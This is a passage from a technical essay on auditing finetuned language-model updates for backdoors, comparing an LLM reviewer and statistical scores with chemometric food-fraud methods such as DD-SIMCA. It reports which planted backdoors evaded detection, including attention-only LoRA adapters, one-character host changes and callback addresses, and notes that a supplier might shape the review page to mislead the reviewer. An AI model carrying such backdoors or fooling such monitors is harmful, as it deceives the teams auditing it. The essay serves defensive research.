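Clean updates also produce out values similar to the 9.9 for "invalid". When Bulut compared each reference update with the other reference updates, the highest out on its page was between 5.8 and 14.2. This is probably partly because the page shows the most strongly raised of 262,144 tokens for each of the 115 answer tokens, and with that many entries, at least one is likely to be rare among 22 reference updates.

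One of Bulut's scripts, the largest-score rule, flags an update if the highest score on its page exceeds 14.2, the lowest threshold that flagged no clean update in the development set. On the test set, the rule flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates. With the threshold lowered to match the reviewer's false-positive rate, it flagged 15. The size of the score is therefore somewhat informative, but which token rises, and where, is much more informative. For example, a rise of "invalid" at "test" is more suspicious than an equally large rise of a comma at a bracket.

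Bulut ran a smaller version of the experiment on a larger model, Gemma 3 1B, with nine backdoored and 27 clean updates, and the same rule classified all 36 correctly. The highest out was between 15.2 and 27.7 for backdoored updates and between 4.7 and 12.2 for clean ones, so the old threshold of 14.2 fell in the gap. With so few updates, this could be luck, but it suggests that a simple score doesn't always fail as it did on the 270M model.

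The overall size of a weight difference also seems to be a poor guide. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, some of which they had finetuned to comply with harmful requests. They report an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74 for size alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful finetune scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

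### The brief as a declaration of intended change

The brief serves the same purpose as a label or purchase contract for food. Bulut gave the reviewer the same pages with different briefs to test whether it took the brief into account.

| What the brief allows | Backdoored updates flagged | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No change of host | 40 of 47 | Flag |
| A redirect to .invalid | 1 of 47 | No flag |
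| A redirect to .example | 42 of 47 | Flag |

The reviewer gave the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the 47 updates. Allowing a redirect also didn't make it more likely to flag clean updates, and it flagged 6 of the 320.

Sixteen updates had a hidden but harmless rule, such as a trigger that made the model rename a variable. The reviewer flagged none of them. This is correct under Bulut's question about security, although a stricter team might want to know about any hidden trigger. The reviewer also flagged none of 16 updates that sent requests to a new partner's hosts, which their brief allowed.

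An ordinary anomaly score could not make these distinctions, because a wanted redirect and an unwanted one can produce the same weight difference. A reader can make them by comparing the page's written description of the change with the brief.

The brief also gives the reviewer an unwanted hint about the backdoor. The standard version mentions hosts and paths, and the prompt defines "security-relevant" partly by where requests go, so both point towards the kind of backdoor that Bulut planted. The page itself came from development work on the same redirect. In food testing, this would count as a semi-targeted method. The study also assumes that the brief is correct, so a team that forgets to mention a change it ordered will get false alarms.

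### Backdoors that the page missed

Bulut tried several other hidden changes, and the detection rate fell as they became less like the one that guided the page's design.

| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a telemetry host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
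| Callback address added to the web address | 2 of 8 |
| Error check that never fails | 0 of 8 |
| Redirect to .invalid, in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The callback address and the broken error check are the most interesting of these because another language model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, proposed them at Bulut's request. Gemini had information about the tasks and Bulut's own backdoors, but not about the method of review. The reviewer flagged only 2 of the 16 harmful updates based on its proposals.

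Bulut considers 16 updates too few for a conclusion. The base model also struggled to learn Gemini's rules, both harmful and harmless, and only 29 of 64 such updates passed the behaviour check. Still, this is the closest the study comes to testing a truly unknown adulterant, and the results do not suggest that the method works on one. Bulut thinks the page reveals rules that replace a whole token at a place the script examines. An extra request inserts text rather than replacing it, so its traces were scattered over the page and the reviewer rarely treated them as a finding.

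The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters because the adapters in the study changed only the attention matrices. The last MLP was therefore identical to the base model's, and the table built from it was empty. The table of directions did list "invalid" on 7 of the 48 pages, but the reviewer flagged none of those either. All 48 backdoors worked, so a team using this page on adapters would have accepted every one. A page designed for adapters might do better.

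No attacker in the study knew about the method or tried to avoid it. Using a language model as the reader also adds a specific risk. The script writes the page from weights that the supplier controls, so a malicious supplier might be able to shape the page to mislead the reviewer. Bulut didn't test this.

### A short script and twelve forward passes

The page already contains so much of the analysis that a language model may not be needed to read it. Bulut wrote a short script, the host-word rule, that looks for rows in which a new word rises at a token belonging to a host name or path. Another script, the trained ranker, learned from the development set which kinds of row are unreliable.

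Bulut also built an alternative to the page, called the output comparison. It runs the base and updated models on the six example tasks with the reference answers attached, which takes twelve forward passes (runs of a text through a model). At each position in an answer, a script records the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the updated model as under the base model. It keeps those that recur at the same answer token in three or more tasks and ranks them partly by how many of 31 clean reference updates show the same pattern. The results go onto a page in the same format, and the reviewer reads it with the same prompt.

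| Evidence | Who or what decides | Backdoored updates flagged | Clean updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page | Reviewer | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Weight page | Host-word rule | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 |
| Weight page | Trained ranker | 15 of 47 | 0 of 320 |
| Weight page | Largest-score rule | 0 of 47 | 0 of 320 |
| Output comparison | Reviewer | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Output comparison | One-line script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 |

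The reviewer had fewer false positives than the host-word rule, but its advantage across all the conditions in Bulut's main comparison was not statistically significant. The average of the rates of correct flags and correct acceptances was 92.8% for the reviewer and 88.8% for the rule. The trained ranker also reached 40 of 47 when Bulut lowered its threshold to match the reviewer's false-positive rate, although choosing the threshold on the test data favours the ranker.

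The language model does have practical advantages. It can work from an ordinary brief, while the scripts need a machine-readable one. It also needed no new threshold on the 1B model, where the host-word rule wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean updates. But the results depend on which language model is used. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the same pages, while a smaller open model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the backdoored updates.

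The reviewer found more backdoors with the output comparison than with the weight page. On full finetunes the difference, 46 against 40, could still be chance (p = 0.07). The difference on LoRA adapters is too large to be chance, since the reviewer flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the output comparison and none from the weights. The output comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor slightly changed the model's ordinary predictions. Where an answer continued with "test", the updated model gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did, while still writing "test". This pair of tokens was in the top row for 45 of the 47 backdoored updates.

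*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of leak. The method compares the scores that a base model and its finetune give to every possible next token on general web text, and counts which tokens the finetuning raises most often. These tokens tend to reveal what the finetuning was about. Petrowitsch and colleagues included the method in their comparison. One of their backdoors made a model talk about whales only when the prompt contained the trigger, yet *Diff Mining* ranked "whale" first on ordinary text. On unmodified backdoors, the method was as good as any other they tested, including those that read weights or internal activations. But it needs a trace in the model's scores on ordinary text, and training can remove that trace while leaving the backdoor in place.

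Twelve forward passes take very little compute for a team that has both models on its own computers, so it has little reason to rely on the weights alone. Checking both weights and outputs may still be useful. Seven of Bulut's backdoored updates were flagged only from the output comparison and one only from the weight page, so a team acting on either flag would have caught all 47. Neither page led to a false alarm on the 80 plain clean updates in the same part of the study. This is an after-the-fact calculation on one kind of backdoor, but it resembles Fonterra's experience that two imperfect tests can work well together.

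### How many references, and from which recipe

Bulut did not test the weight page without the reference updates, so the study doesn't show how much they contribute. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a related method with and without clean references. To find the trigger, the method measures how strongly the weight changes in a model's early layers respond to each token. In the raw measurements, two unrelated clean finetunes ranked the vocabulary similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw signal came from the base model rather than from any particular finetune. Khilar therefore expressed each token's value as a number of standard deviations from its average in clean finetunes. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised method found part of the trigger every time and the raw one never did.

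Five clean finetunes were enough for this, and they did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. That is far fewer than the 200 samples per class that food researchers recommend for optical methods. Finetunes made in-house with one recipe probably vary much less than milk or pepper from many producers. But a handful of references may give a poor idea of how extreme a clean model can be. In Khilar's tests, the highest value at the same place in the network differed by a factor of two to three between clean models, which makes it hard to set a threshold.

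Bao and colleagues also found that a small reference set can be enough. They locate an update relative to finetunes trained for harmful compliance, for refusal and for ordinary tasks, and four to eight references of each kind gave nearly the same results as sixteen. Unlike Bulut's references, some of theirs were harmful. But having enough references of one kind doesn't make up for lacking another. Without backdoored references, their method did worse than guessing on backdoors with a trigger (an AUROC of 0.23), and adding such references raised the AUROC to 0.72.

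Differences in training settings are likely to cause more trouble than the number of references. All of Bulut's reference updates used the same settings as the updates under review, but real suppliers' updates won't match the references so closely. Khilar tested six clean models in an experiment that included changes to the learning rate (the size of each training step). The method wrongly flagged two of them, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, though their scores exceeded the threshold by only about 5%.

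Khilar then rescaled every weight difference to the typical size among clean finetunes before computing the score. This removed both false positives, and the method still flagged every backdoored model. The correction is easy to apply, and a team that doesn't know its supplier's learning rate should probably use something like it. But rescaling adjusts only the size of a weight difference, so it won't help if a supplier's data or methods push the weights in directions that none of the references cover.

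A team could also widen its library with public finetunes, which come from many different recipes. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) used 37 harmless public finetunes and merged models as the clean comparison for detecting models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The audit also needs a trusted copy of the original model, and it combines a weight measure with a measure of internal activations. On model families that Hurtado had left out when setting the threshold, it flagged 11% of the harmless models. This figure can't be compared directly with Bulut's 2.2% because the target and the method both differ.

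Even that collection contained no models finetuned to refuse more often, and Hurtado warns that the weight measure can't distinguish such a change from the removal of refusals. The real false-positive rate could therefore be higher than 11% for a team whose suppliers make their models more cautious.

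## Almond powder: computing a chemometric anomaly score

Bulut's largest-score rule scored each update by the most extreme row on its page. Food chemists normally compute an anomaly score from the whole fingerprint. Their most common method is soft independent modelling of class analogy (SIMCA), which Svante Wold introduced in 1976. It builds a one-class model, which describes a single group of similar samples, such as authentic almond powders. *Class modelling by soft independent modelling of class analogy* (Vitale, Cocchi and colleagues, 2023) compares several versions, which differ mainly in where they draw the boundary around the class. Data-driven SIMCA (DD-SIMCA) estimates the boundary from the reference set.

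Faqeerzada and colleagues used DD-SIMCA on almond powder. Almonds are expensive, so fraudsters stretch the powder with ground apricot kernels, which look and smell similar, or with peanuts, which can kill someone with a peanut allergy. The researchers bought two varieties of almond powder from a manufacturer and used 50 pure samples of each as the reference set. They recorded each sample's spectrum in mid-infrared and near-infrared light and built a separate model for each range.

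Powder grains scatter light, which can shift a whole spectrum up or down for reasons unrelated to the powder's composition. To reduce this effect, the researchers sieved all the powders through the same mesh. They also standardised each spectrum by subtracting its own average and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Two distances from the authentic samples

The laboratory puts the reference spectra in a table X, with one row per sample and one column per wavelength, and subtracts the average spectrum from every row. Principal component analysis then splits the table into two parts:

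X = TPᵀ + E

P holds the main patterns of variation among the authentic spectra. T holds the scores, which measure how much of each pattern each sample contains. E holds the residuals, the part of each spectrum that the patterns can't reproduce. The almond models used four patterns, so four scores and a residual replaced the roughly 1,500 numbers in a near-infrared spectrum.

For each sample, the laboratory calculates two distances. De Morais Filho, de Morais and colleagues (2025), in *One-Class Genetic Algorithm for Authentication Analysis of Spectrochemical Data*, who used the method on medical samples, write them as follows:

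h = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … (one term per pattern)

v = e₁² + e₂² + … (one term per wavelength)

The score distance h measures how extreme a sample is within the model. Each t is one of the sample's scores, and λ is the sum of the squares of that score over the reference set. Dividing by λ makes a large score count for less if authentic samples also vary a lot in that respect. The orthogonal distance v measures the size of the residual, which Fonterra's milk model also used. For a new sample, the laboratory keeps the old patterns and λ values and calculates only the scores and residuals.

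A new adulterant usually shows up in v. If a fraudster replaces a fraction f of the powder, the spectrum becomes roughly

almond + f × (adulterant − almond)

The patterns come from pure almonds, so they can reproduce only differences among almonds. Peanuts also differ from almonds in other ways, and those differences end up in the residual.

Small amounts are much harder to detect than large ones. Since v is a sum of squares, the adulterant's contribution to it grows with f². Adding 5% peanut contributes a quarter as much as adding 10%, and a hundredth as much as adding 50%, so it can easily be indistinguishable from ordinary noise.

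An adulterant can also go undetected if it changes the food in a way that authentic samples already vary. If the reference almonds differed greatly in fat and an adulterant changed only the fat content, the mixture would look like a somewhat fattier or leaner almond. A model with too many patterns can also reproduce part of the adulterant's spectrum. If it has too few, natural variation ends up in the residual, and the laboratory has to tolerate large values of v.

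### One score and its threshold

The two distances are on different scales, so DD-SIMCA divides each by its average in the reference set, h₀ or v₀, and adds them with weights:

c = N_h·h/h₀ + N_v·v/v₀

The weights N_h and N_v are degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent quantities that contribute to each distance. Rodionova, Kucheryavskiy and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Efficient tools for principal component analysis of complex data*, explain that both distances approximately follow a scaled chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of N squared, independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It has mean N and variance 2N, so the laboratory can work out N from the average and the variance s² of the distances in its reference set:

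N_v = 2v₀²/s_v²

It calculates N_h in the same way. For example, if v has an average of 3 and a variance of 3, N_v is 6. The result is usually far below the number of wavelengths, because readings at neighbouring wavelengths tend to rise and fall together.

For authentic samples, c then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N_h + N_v degrees of freedom. The laboratory chooses a small probability α, sets the limit that c exceeds with probability α under this distribution, and flags any sample above it. With N_h = 4 and N_v = 6, the average c is 10, and the limit is 23.2 for α = 0.01 and 18.3 for α = 0.05. The table applies these limits to three invented powders.

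| Powder | h/h₀ | v/v₀ | c | Verdict at α = 0.05 | Verdict at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 1.0 | 10.8 | Typical | Typical |
| Unusual in both respects | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | Atypical | Typical |
| Large residual | 1.2 | 4.0 | 28.8 | Atypical | Atypical |

Because c is a sum, a sample with a small residual can have a larger score distance and still pass. A simpler version of SIMCA sets a separate limit for each distance, and a sample must be within both. The calculation doesn't depend on light or food, so an auditing team could also apply it to weight differences.

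As with milk, bad reference samples can distort the limit. Rodionova and colleagues demonstrated this by adding six moderate outliers to 80 simulated training spectra. They found only some of the outliers with the usual estimates, but all six with estimates based on the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which extreme values affect much less. They recommend calculating N both ways, since a large difference suggests that the reference set contains outliers or mixes several populations.

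### What α promises

The almond researchers set α at 0.01. If new authentic samples vary as the reference samples do, and the chi-squared approximation is good, the model should wrongly flag about 1% of the new samples. So a laboratory that tests 1,000 authentic batches should expect about ten false alarms even if the method works as intended.

About one of the 100 almond spectra in the reference set should also fall outside the limit. Rodionova and colleagues call such samples extreme and distinguish them from outliers, which lie beyond a second, more distant limit. This second limit depends on the size of the reference set. The almond researchers set it so that there was only a 1% chance of at least one of 100 regular samples falling beyond it. A laboratory should investigate and remove outliers but keep extreme samples, because removing those would tighten the boundary and increase false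 alarms. In the near-infrared model, three of the 100 almond spectra were extreme, which could easily be chance.

α doesn't say how many adulterated samples the model will catch, because that depends on the adulterant and the amount. It also doesn't cover authentic samples that differ from the reference set. All of the almond powder came from one manufacturer, and the 100 reference samples seem to be portions of only two products, which would make them close to pseudo-replicates. The test samples were of the same two varieties. Genuine almonds from another country or harvest might well be atypical under this model, and Faqeerzada and colleagues suggest adding other varieties, origins and storage times. Checking that the real false-positive rate matches α takes many more authentic samples than this study had.

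### What the almond models caught

For the first almond variety, the researchers added each adulterant at ten levels, from 5% to 50%, and made ten test samples at each level. For the second variety, they used four levels from 7% to 30%. The table shows how many adulterated samples DD-SIMCA flagged.

| Light | Adulterant | First variety, 5% to 50% | Second variety, 7% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-infrared | Apricot | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 |
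| Mid-infrared | Peanut | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 |
| Near-infrared | Apricot | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 |
| Near-infrared | Peanut | 91 of 100 | 37 of 40 |

The mid-infrared model also accepted every pure test sample. The near-infrared model wrongly flagged one pure sample, in a set of 15.

The near-infrared model missed nine samples in the first variety, all containing 5% peanut, and three in the second, all containing 7%. The 91% detection rate for the first variety is therefore an average of one in ten at 5% and ten in ten at every higher level. The rate would have been 100% if the test set had started at 10%, so a detection rate for an untargeted method means little without the adulterant levels tested.

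Replacing 5% of the almonds with peanuts saves a fraudster only a little money. But people with a peanut allergy can react to far less peanut than that, so a manufacturer using the mid-infrared model would still need a targeted peanut test.

The difference between the two models probably comes from the measurement, since both models used the same statistics. Mid-infrared light excites the basic vibrations of chemical bonds, which give fairly distinct peaks. Near-infrared spectra contain more complicated combinations of these vibrations, with peaks 10 to 100 times less intense. The researchers cite two earlier near-infrared studies, on raspberry purée and the medicinal plant echinacea, that also had trouble below about 10% adulteration.

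Faqeerzada and colleagues also tried another one-class method, one-class partial least squares. On the near-infrared spectra, it detected all 140 peanut-adulterated samples, including the 12 that DD-SIMCA had missed, but it wrongly flagged pure powder in 7 of 60 tests, compared with 1 of 60 for DD-SIMCA. Part of its higher detection rate may come from a tighter boundary. On the mid-infrared spectra, it did worse than DD-SIMCA in both respects, missing two adulterated samples and wrongly flagging three pure ones.

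The perfect mid-infrared result may be slightly optimistic. The researchers chose the number of patterns by how well the model accepted pure samples, but they also used the test results to argue that fewer than four would not be enough. In one test set, the pure and adulterated samples lay close together. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues found in *One class classification (class modelling)* that studies often don't explain how they chose the number of patterns, or wrongly base the choice on the test samples.

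### Why not train on known frauds?

The almond researchers did not train a two-class model to separate pure almond from adulterated powder, although they had samples containing apricot and peanut. Strani and colleagues argue that "authentic" and "everything else" make an ill-posed pair of classes. The members of a class should resemble one another, but adulterated foods may have nothing in common except that they are not authentic. Nobody can collect a representative sample of adulterated foods either, because it would have to include future frauds.

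A two-class model assigns every sample to one of its two classes. A model trained on apricot and peanut would learn how these differ from almond. Almond powder cut with starch might not differ from pure almond in those ways, so the model could class it as pure even if its spectrum were unlike that of any real almond. A one-class model would probably flag it because of its large residual.

The boundary of a two-class model also depends on which fraudulent samples the laboratory has. Oliveri's *Class-modelling in food analytical chemistry* shows in a two-dimensional example that small changes to the set of non-authentic samples can move this boundary considerably, while the one-class boundary around the authentic samples stays the same. Oliveri also points out that for an olive oil with a protected origin, the second class would have to represent all the olive oil produced elsewhere in the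 world.

Many researchers use such models anyway. Oliveri reviewed 100 papers on food authenticity from the previous ten years and found that more than half used methods that separate predefined classes. He partly blames the software, which offered few one-class methods. But some researchers choose two-class models deliberately. *Use of energy dispersive X-ray fluorescence as screening method*, a study of adulterated oregano, argues that SIMCA is worse at telling groups apart because it is designed to describe a single group. It adds that forcing every sample into one of two classes is harmless here, since all oregano is either adulterated or not. The study's two-class model detected 112 of 138 adulterated samples, or 81%.

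The argument about performance is reasonable, because examples of a fraud contain information that a one-class model never uses. Models trained on such examples can be extremely accurate when the fraud is familiar. In *Quantification and Detection of Ground Garlic Adulteration Using Fourier-Transform Near-Infrared Reflectance Spectra*, one such model correctly distinguished between garlic samples with different adulterants in 99.66% of test cases.

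The argument about forced choices is weaker, because the adulterated oregano a laboratory receives next year may not resemble the adulterated oregano in its training set, even though all oregano is either adulterated or not. When some possible adulterants are unknown, the garlic study instead recommends a rule that can assign a sample to none of the known groups. *Authenticity Identification and Quantitative Analysis of Dendrobium officinale Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, a study of a medicinal orchid, likewise adds a DD-SIMCA model because its multi-class models, though accurate, need training data for every class.

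Some laboratories compromise by building a one-class model from authentic samples and using known frauds only to tune its settings. Vitale and colleagues tried this with 20 spectra of an Italian craft beer and 40 of other beers. Tuning on the other beers gave a better balance between accepting the craft beer and rejecting the rest. But the test used the same kinds of beer as the tuning, and they warn that the method can introduce a bias when the samples tested differ from those used for tuning. PyChemAuth's software guide, *Authentication with DD-SIMCA*, makes the same point, noting that there are "an infinite number of inauthentic things".

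Strani and colleagues describe studies that use both kinds of model in turn, first a one-class model to decide whether a product is authentic, then a multi-class model to identify the type of fraud. This seems the best use of known frauds, as long as the laboratory remembers that the second model can only assign a product to one of the frauds it was trained on.

### Why an atypical sample is not yet a fraud

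De Andrade and colleagues also applied two models in turn to guaraná. As described earlier, their one-class DD-SIMCA model rejected market powders, most of which the second model estimated to contain almost no added caffeine.

This can happen because the orthogonal distance, v, rises when a powder's balance of compounds differs in a way not seen among the Maués samples, whether the cause is an adulterant or the powder's origin or roasting. The product labels didn't say exactly where the guaraná was grown, so the researchers call a rejected sample anomalous relative to Maués guaraná and don't treat the rejection as confirmation of any particular fraud. At one point, however, they describe the market results as a strong suspicion of noncompliance, which goes further than their caffeine estimates support.

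Caffeine is also a difficult adulterant for a one-class model, because guaraná naturally contains a lot of it, in varying amounts. The researchers think this variation is probably why their model missed one sample with 1% added caffeine. They also chose the model's settings partly by how well it rejected the caffeine-spiked samples, so its accuracy of over 99% doesn't reliably indicate how well it would detect a different adulterant.

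The caffeine estimates can't prove fraud either. The highest was 1.8%, but natural and synthetic caffeine are the same molecule, and the researchers trained the second model only on guaraná from Maués. A market powder naturally rich in caffeine could plausibly get the same estimate as a spiked one.

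## The same anomaly score applied to a finetuned model

To apply the DD-SIMCA calculation to a finetuned model, an auditor must first decide what to measure. A chemist's spectrometer produces a fixed set of measurements, but there are many ways to describe a weight difference in numbers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor trusts a base model with 18 layers and receives an update meant to make it write better Python code. The auditor makes 60 clean finetunes for the same purpose, using data inspected in-house. The auditor uses 40 of them as the reference set and sets the other 20 aside for a later check.

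The auditor reduces each finetune's weight difference to 48 features. Eighteen of these give the size of the change in each layer, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Another 18 give, for one matrix per layer, the share of its squared change that lies along its four strongest singular directions. The remaining 12 measure how strongly the changes in the last layer favour chosen tokens, such as "http" and "password".

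These features have different units, so the auditor standardises each one by subtracting its reference average and dividing by its reference standard deviation. The table shows three of the delivered update's 48 features.

| Feature | Reference average | Reference standard deviation | Delivered update | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change, layer 12 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.7 |
| Share of top four directions, layer 12 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
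| Score for "http" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Principal component analysis of the 40 references gives three main patterns. One might be that the changes in all layers get larger or smaller together. The auditor then calculates the score distance h and the orthogonal distance v for every reference and for the delivered update.

| Distance | Reference average | Reference variance | Delivered update | Delivered update ÷ average |
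|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.075 | 0.00375 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| v | 12 | 57.6 | 37.2 | 3.1 |

The averages and variances give the degrees of freedom, and these give the anomaly score:

N_h = 2 × 0.075² / 0.00375 = 3

N_v = 2 × 12² / 57.6 = 5

c = 3 × 1.2 + 5 × 3.1 = 19.1

With eight degrees of freedom, the limit is 15.5 for α = 0.05 and 20.1 for α = 0.01. The update is therefore atypical at the 5% level but typical at the 1% level. If the chi-squared approximation holds, about 1.4% of clean updates would score at least this high. The auditor should choose α before calculating the score, because the classification of an update like this one depends on α.

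About four-fifths of the score comes from v, and the auditor can check which features account for it. If the three patterns predict a standardised value of 0.4 for "http", the residual for that feature is 4.1. Its square, 16.8, is nearly half of v. The supplier may have used more training examples with web addresses, or a backdoor may be adding web requests, and the auditor can't tell which from the score.

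### Which features to measure

The published evidence on features is contradictory. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* tested five features of adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, all calculated from one layer's attention matrices. The detector measures how many standard deviations each feature is from its average in 400 clean adapters, then combines the five results into one score. In the paper's worked example, no feature of a backdoored adapter is more than 2.8 standard deviations from the average, but the combined score of 0.880 is well above the threshold of 0.718. The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean and 48 of 50 backdoored test adapters. However, it is a two-class model, so setting the threshold and the importance of each feature required examples of backdoored adapters.

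Two features received over 80% of the weight in that detector: the share of the change held by the strongest singular direction, and kurtosis, which is high when a few weights change far more than the rest. The researchers concluded that a backdoor concentrates the change in a few directions.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion using adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Measures of the size of the weight change separated backdoored from clean adapters almost perfectly, while several measures of its concentration did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64. But spectral entropy, which falls when a change is concentrated in fewer directions, was lower in the backdoored adapters, with an AUROC of up to 0.92. The paper's claim that its results "decisively" reject the concentration hypothesis therefore seems too strong.

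The two studies used different models and tasks, and the Qwen adapters also changed the MLP matrices, so it's hard to say why the results differ. An auditor should probably include both kinds of feature. A one-class model has an advantage here because it flags unusual values in either direction, so the auditor doesn't have to predict whether a backdoor will raise or lower them.

Token scores are easier to interpret, but they depend on choosing the right tokens. A later version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* looked for forms of "HACK", part of the backdoor's output, among the 20 tokens that the strongest singular direction favoured most. The first such token ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but was usually absent at 1%. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor who chooses 12 tokens in advance could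 easily leave out the one that matters. Searching the whole vocabulary, as Bulut's page does, avoids this problem, but then even clean updates have some extreme scores.

Adding features doesn't always help either. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, measured the activations of one late layer in image classifiers. When they included additional layers, detection consistently got worse, which they attribute to noise.

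### A few dozen references and millions of weights

If we skipped the features and used every weight change as a measurement, each of Bulut's full finetunes would be a point in a space with about 100 million axes. Forty references are too few to show how clean finetunes vary in that many directions.

40 references span at most 39 directions once the auditor subtracts their average. A model with 39 patterns therefore reproduces every reference exactly, and v is zero for all of them. Any new clean finetune will contain changes that these patterns can't reproduce, so its v will be above zero, v/v₀ will be infinite, and it will look atypical.

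Using fewer patterns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose clean weight differences share an average change, and each also has an individual part. These parts are equal in size and at right angles to one another. Independent random changes to millions of weights would look roughly like this. If the squared size of each individual part is 1, the distances are as follows.

| Patterns used | Average v of the 40 references | v of a new clean update | Ratio |
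|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 39 | 0 | 1.03 | Infinite |

The new update is as normal as the references in every row. It scores higher only because the auditor fitted the patterns to the references and not to the new update.

Reducing the weights to 48 features makes this effect much smaller, but the auditor should still measure it with the 20 clean updates set aside earlier. Suppose their average v/v₀ is 1.4 instead of 1. The original v₀ of 12 is then too low, and 16.8 is more realistic. For the delivered update, v/v₀ falls from 3.1 to 2.2 and the score from 19.1 to 14.7. This is below even the 5% limit, so the update now counts as typical at both levels.

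Another option is to leave out each reference in turn, build the model from the other 39 and score the one left out. This gives 40 held-out scores without extra training. The auditor could also set the limit from percentiles of the held-out scores, without assuming a chi-squared distribution. Vitale and colleagues describe a percentile method for SIMCA but say it works best with relatively large samples. Twenty scores are certainly too few to locate a 1% limit.

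### A detector calibrated only on clean updates

MIST, Pasini and colleagues' detector for image classifiers, seems to be the closest published counterpart to this procedure. To calibrate it without backdoored models, they split their trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and finetune it on the other. They repeat this 15 times with different splits to get 15 examples of a clean update.

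MIST then runs each model on the same clean test images before and after finetuning, and records the distribution of activations in the last convolutional layer separately for each predicted class. The distance between the old and new distributions gives one number per class, so an update to a ten-class model has ten features. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average clean update. Like h, this distance accounts for how much the features normally vary, but it also accounts for correlations between them. MIST flags an update if its score exceeds a chi-squared limit that only one clean update in 1,000 should exceed.

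The chi-squared limit assumes that the team knows the normal variation exactly, which it can't learn from 15 reference updates. Vitale and colleagues give a formula for the limit that accounts for the number of references. For ten features and 15 references, it implies that more than half of new clean updates would exceed the chi-squared limit if the team estimated the variation in the ordinary way. The ordinary calculation wouldn't work at all with the 43 classes in one of the data sets, because 15 references vary in at most 14 directions.

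MIST handles this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated variation towards a simpler pattern in which all features vary equally and independently. This keeps the score from growing too large in directions where the 15 references happen to vary little. It seems to work well enough, since Pasini and colleagues report that false positives were rare and most errors were missed backdoors.

MIST classified an average of 95% of the models correctly across four data sets and eight types of attack, compared with 75% for the best of three existing detectors. Its accuracy ranged from 100% on traffic signs to 86% on faces, where the images are more varied. These figures combine clean and backdoored models, so they are not detection rates.

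The results may not carry over to language models. MIST needs the original training data and a set of clean test images, and it measures activations rather than weights. An image classifier also has a fixed list of classes to compare, which has no obvious equivalent in a language model. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor can get a useful threshold from a few clean updates if the statistics account for the small sample.

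### When the backdoor is a small part of the change

The study of Qwen adapters also set its thresholds from clean adapters alone. Its best weight statistic measured how much the size of the change varied across the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies. The threshold was the highest value among four clean adapters, and all 30 backdoored adapters exceeded it.

This result is probably optimistic. The study chose the statistic from 19 candidates by comparing clean and backdoored adapters, so that choice relied on knowledge of the backdoor. The false-positive rate was zero by construction, because the threshold was set using the same four clean adapters on which that rate was measured.

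On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the AUROC of this statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.645, and 11 of 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean adapter. None of the 19 candidate statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. The main cause was the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Changing the seed altered the statistic by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while changing the number of poisoned examples with the same seed altered it by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. On average, a backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of it on the larger one.

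The backdoors were at least as strong on the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work 96% of the time. The smaller model needed 23 to exceed 90%. Unlike an adulterant added for profit, a backdoor can work reliably while adding very little to the weight difference. Adding more clean references wouldn't solve this, because it would only give a more precise measurement of how much the clean and backdoored adapters overlap.

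The size of a weight change is especially insensitive to small additions. If a backdoor adds a change a quarter as large as the clean one and at right angles to it, the total size grows by only 3%, since √(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 1.03. The most affected type of matrix in the smaller Qwen model grew by about that much. Features that record the direction of the change may therefore reveal backdoors that its size doesn't, provided that clean updates rarely move in the backdoor's direction.

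### When the supplier uses a different recipe

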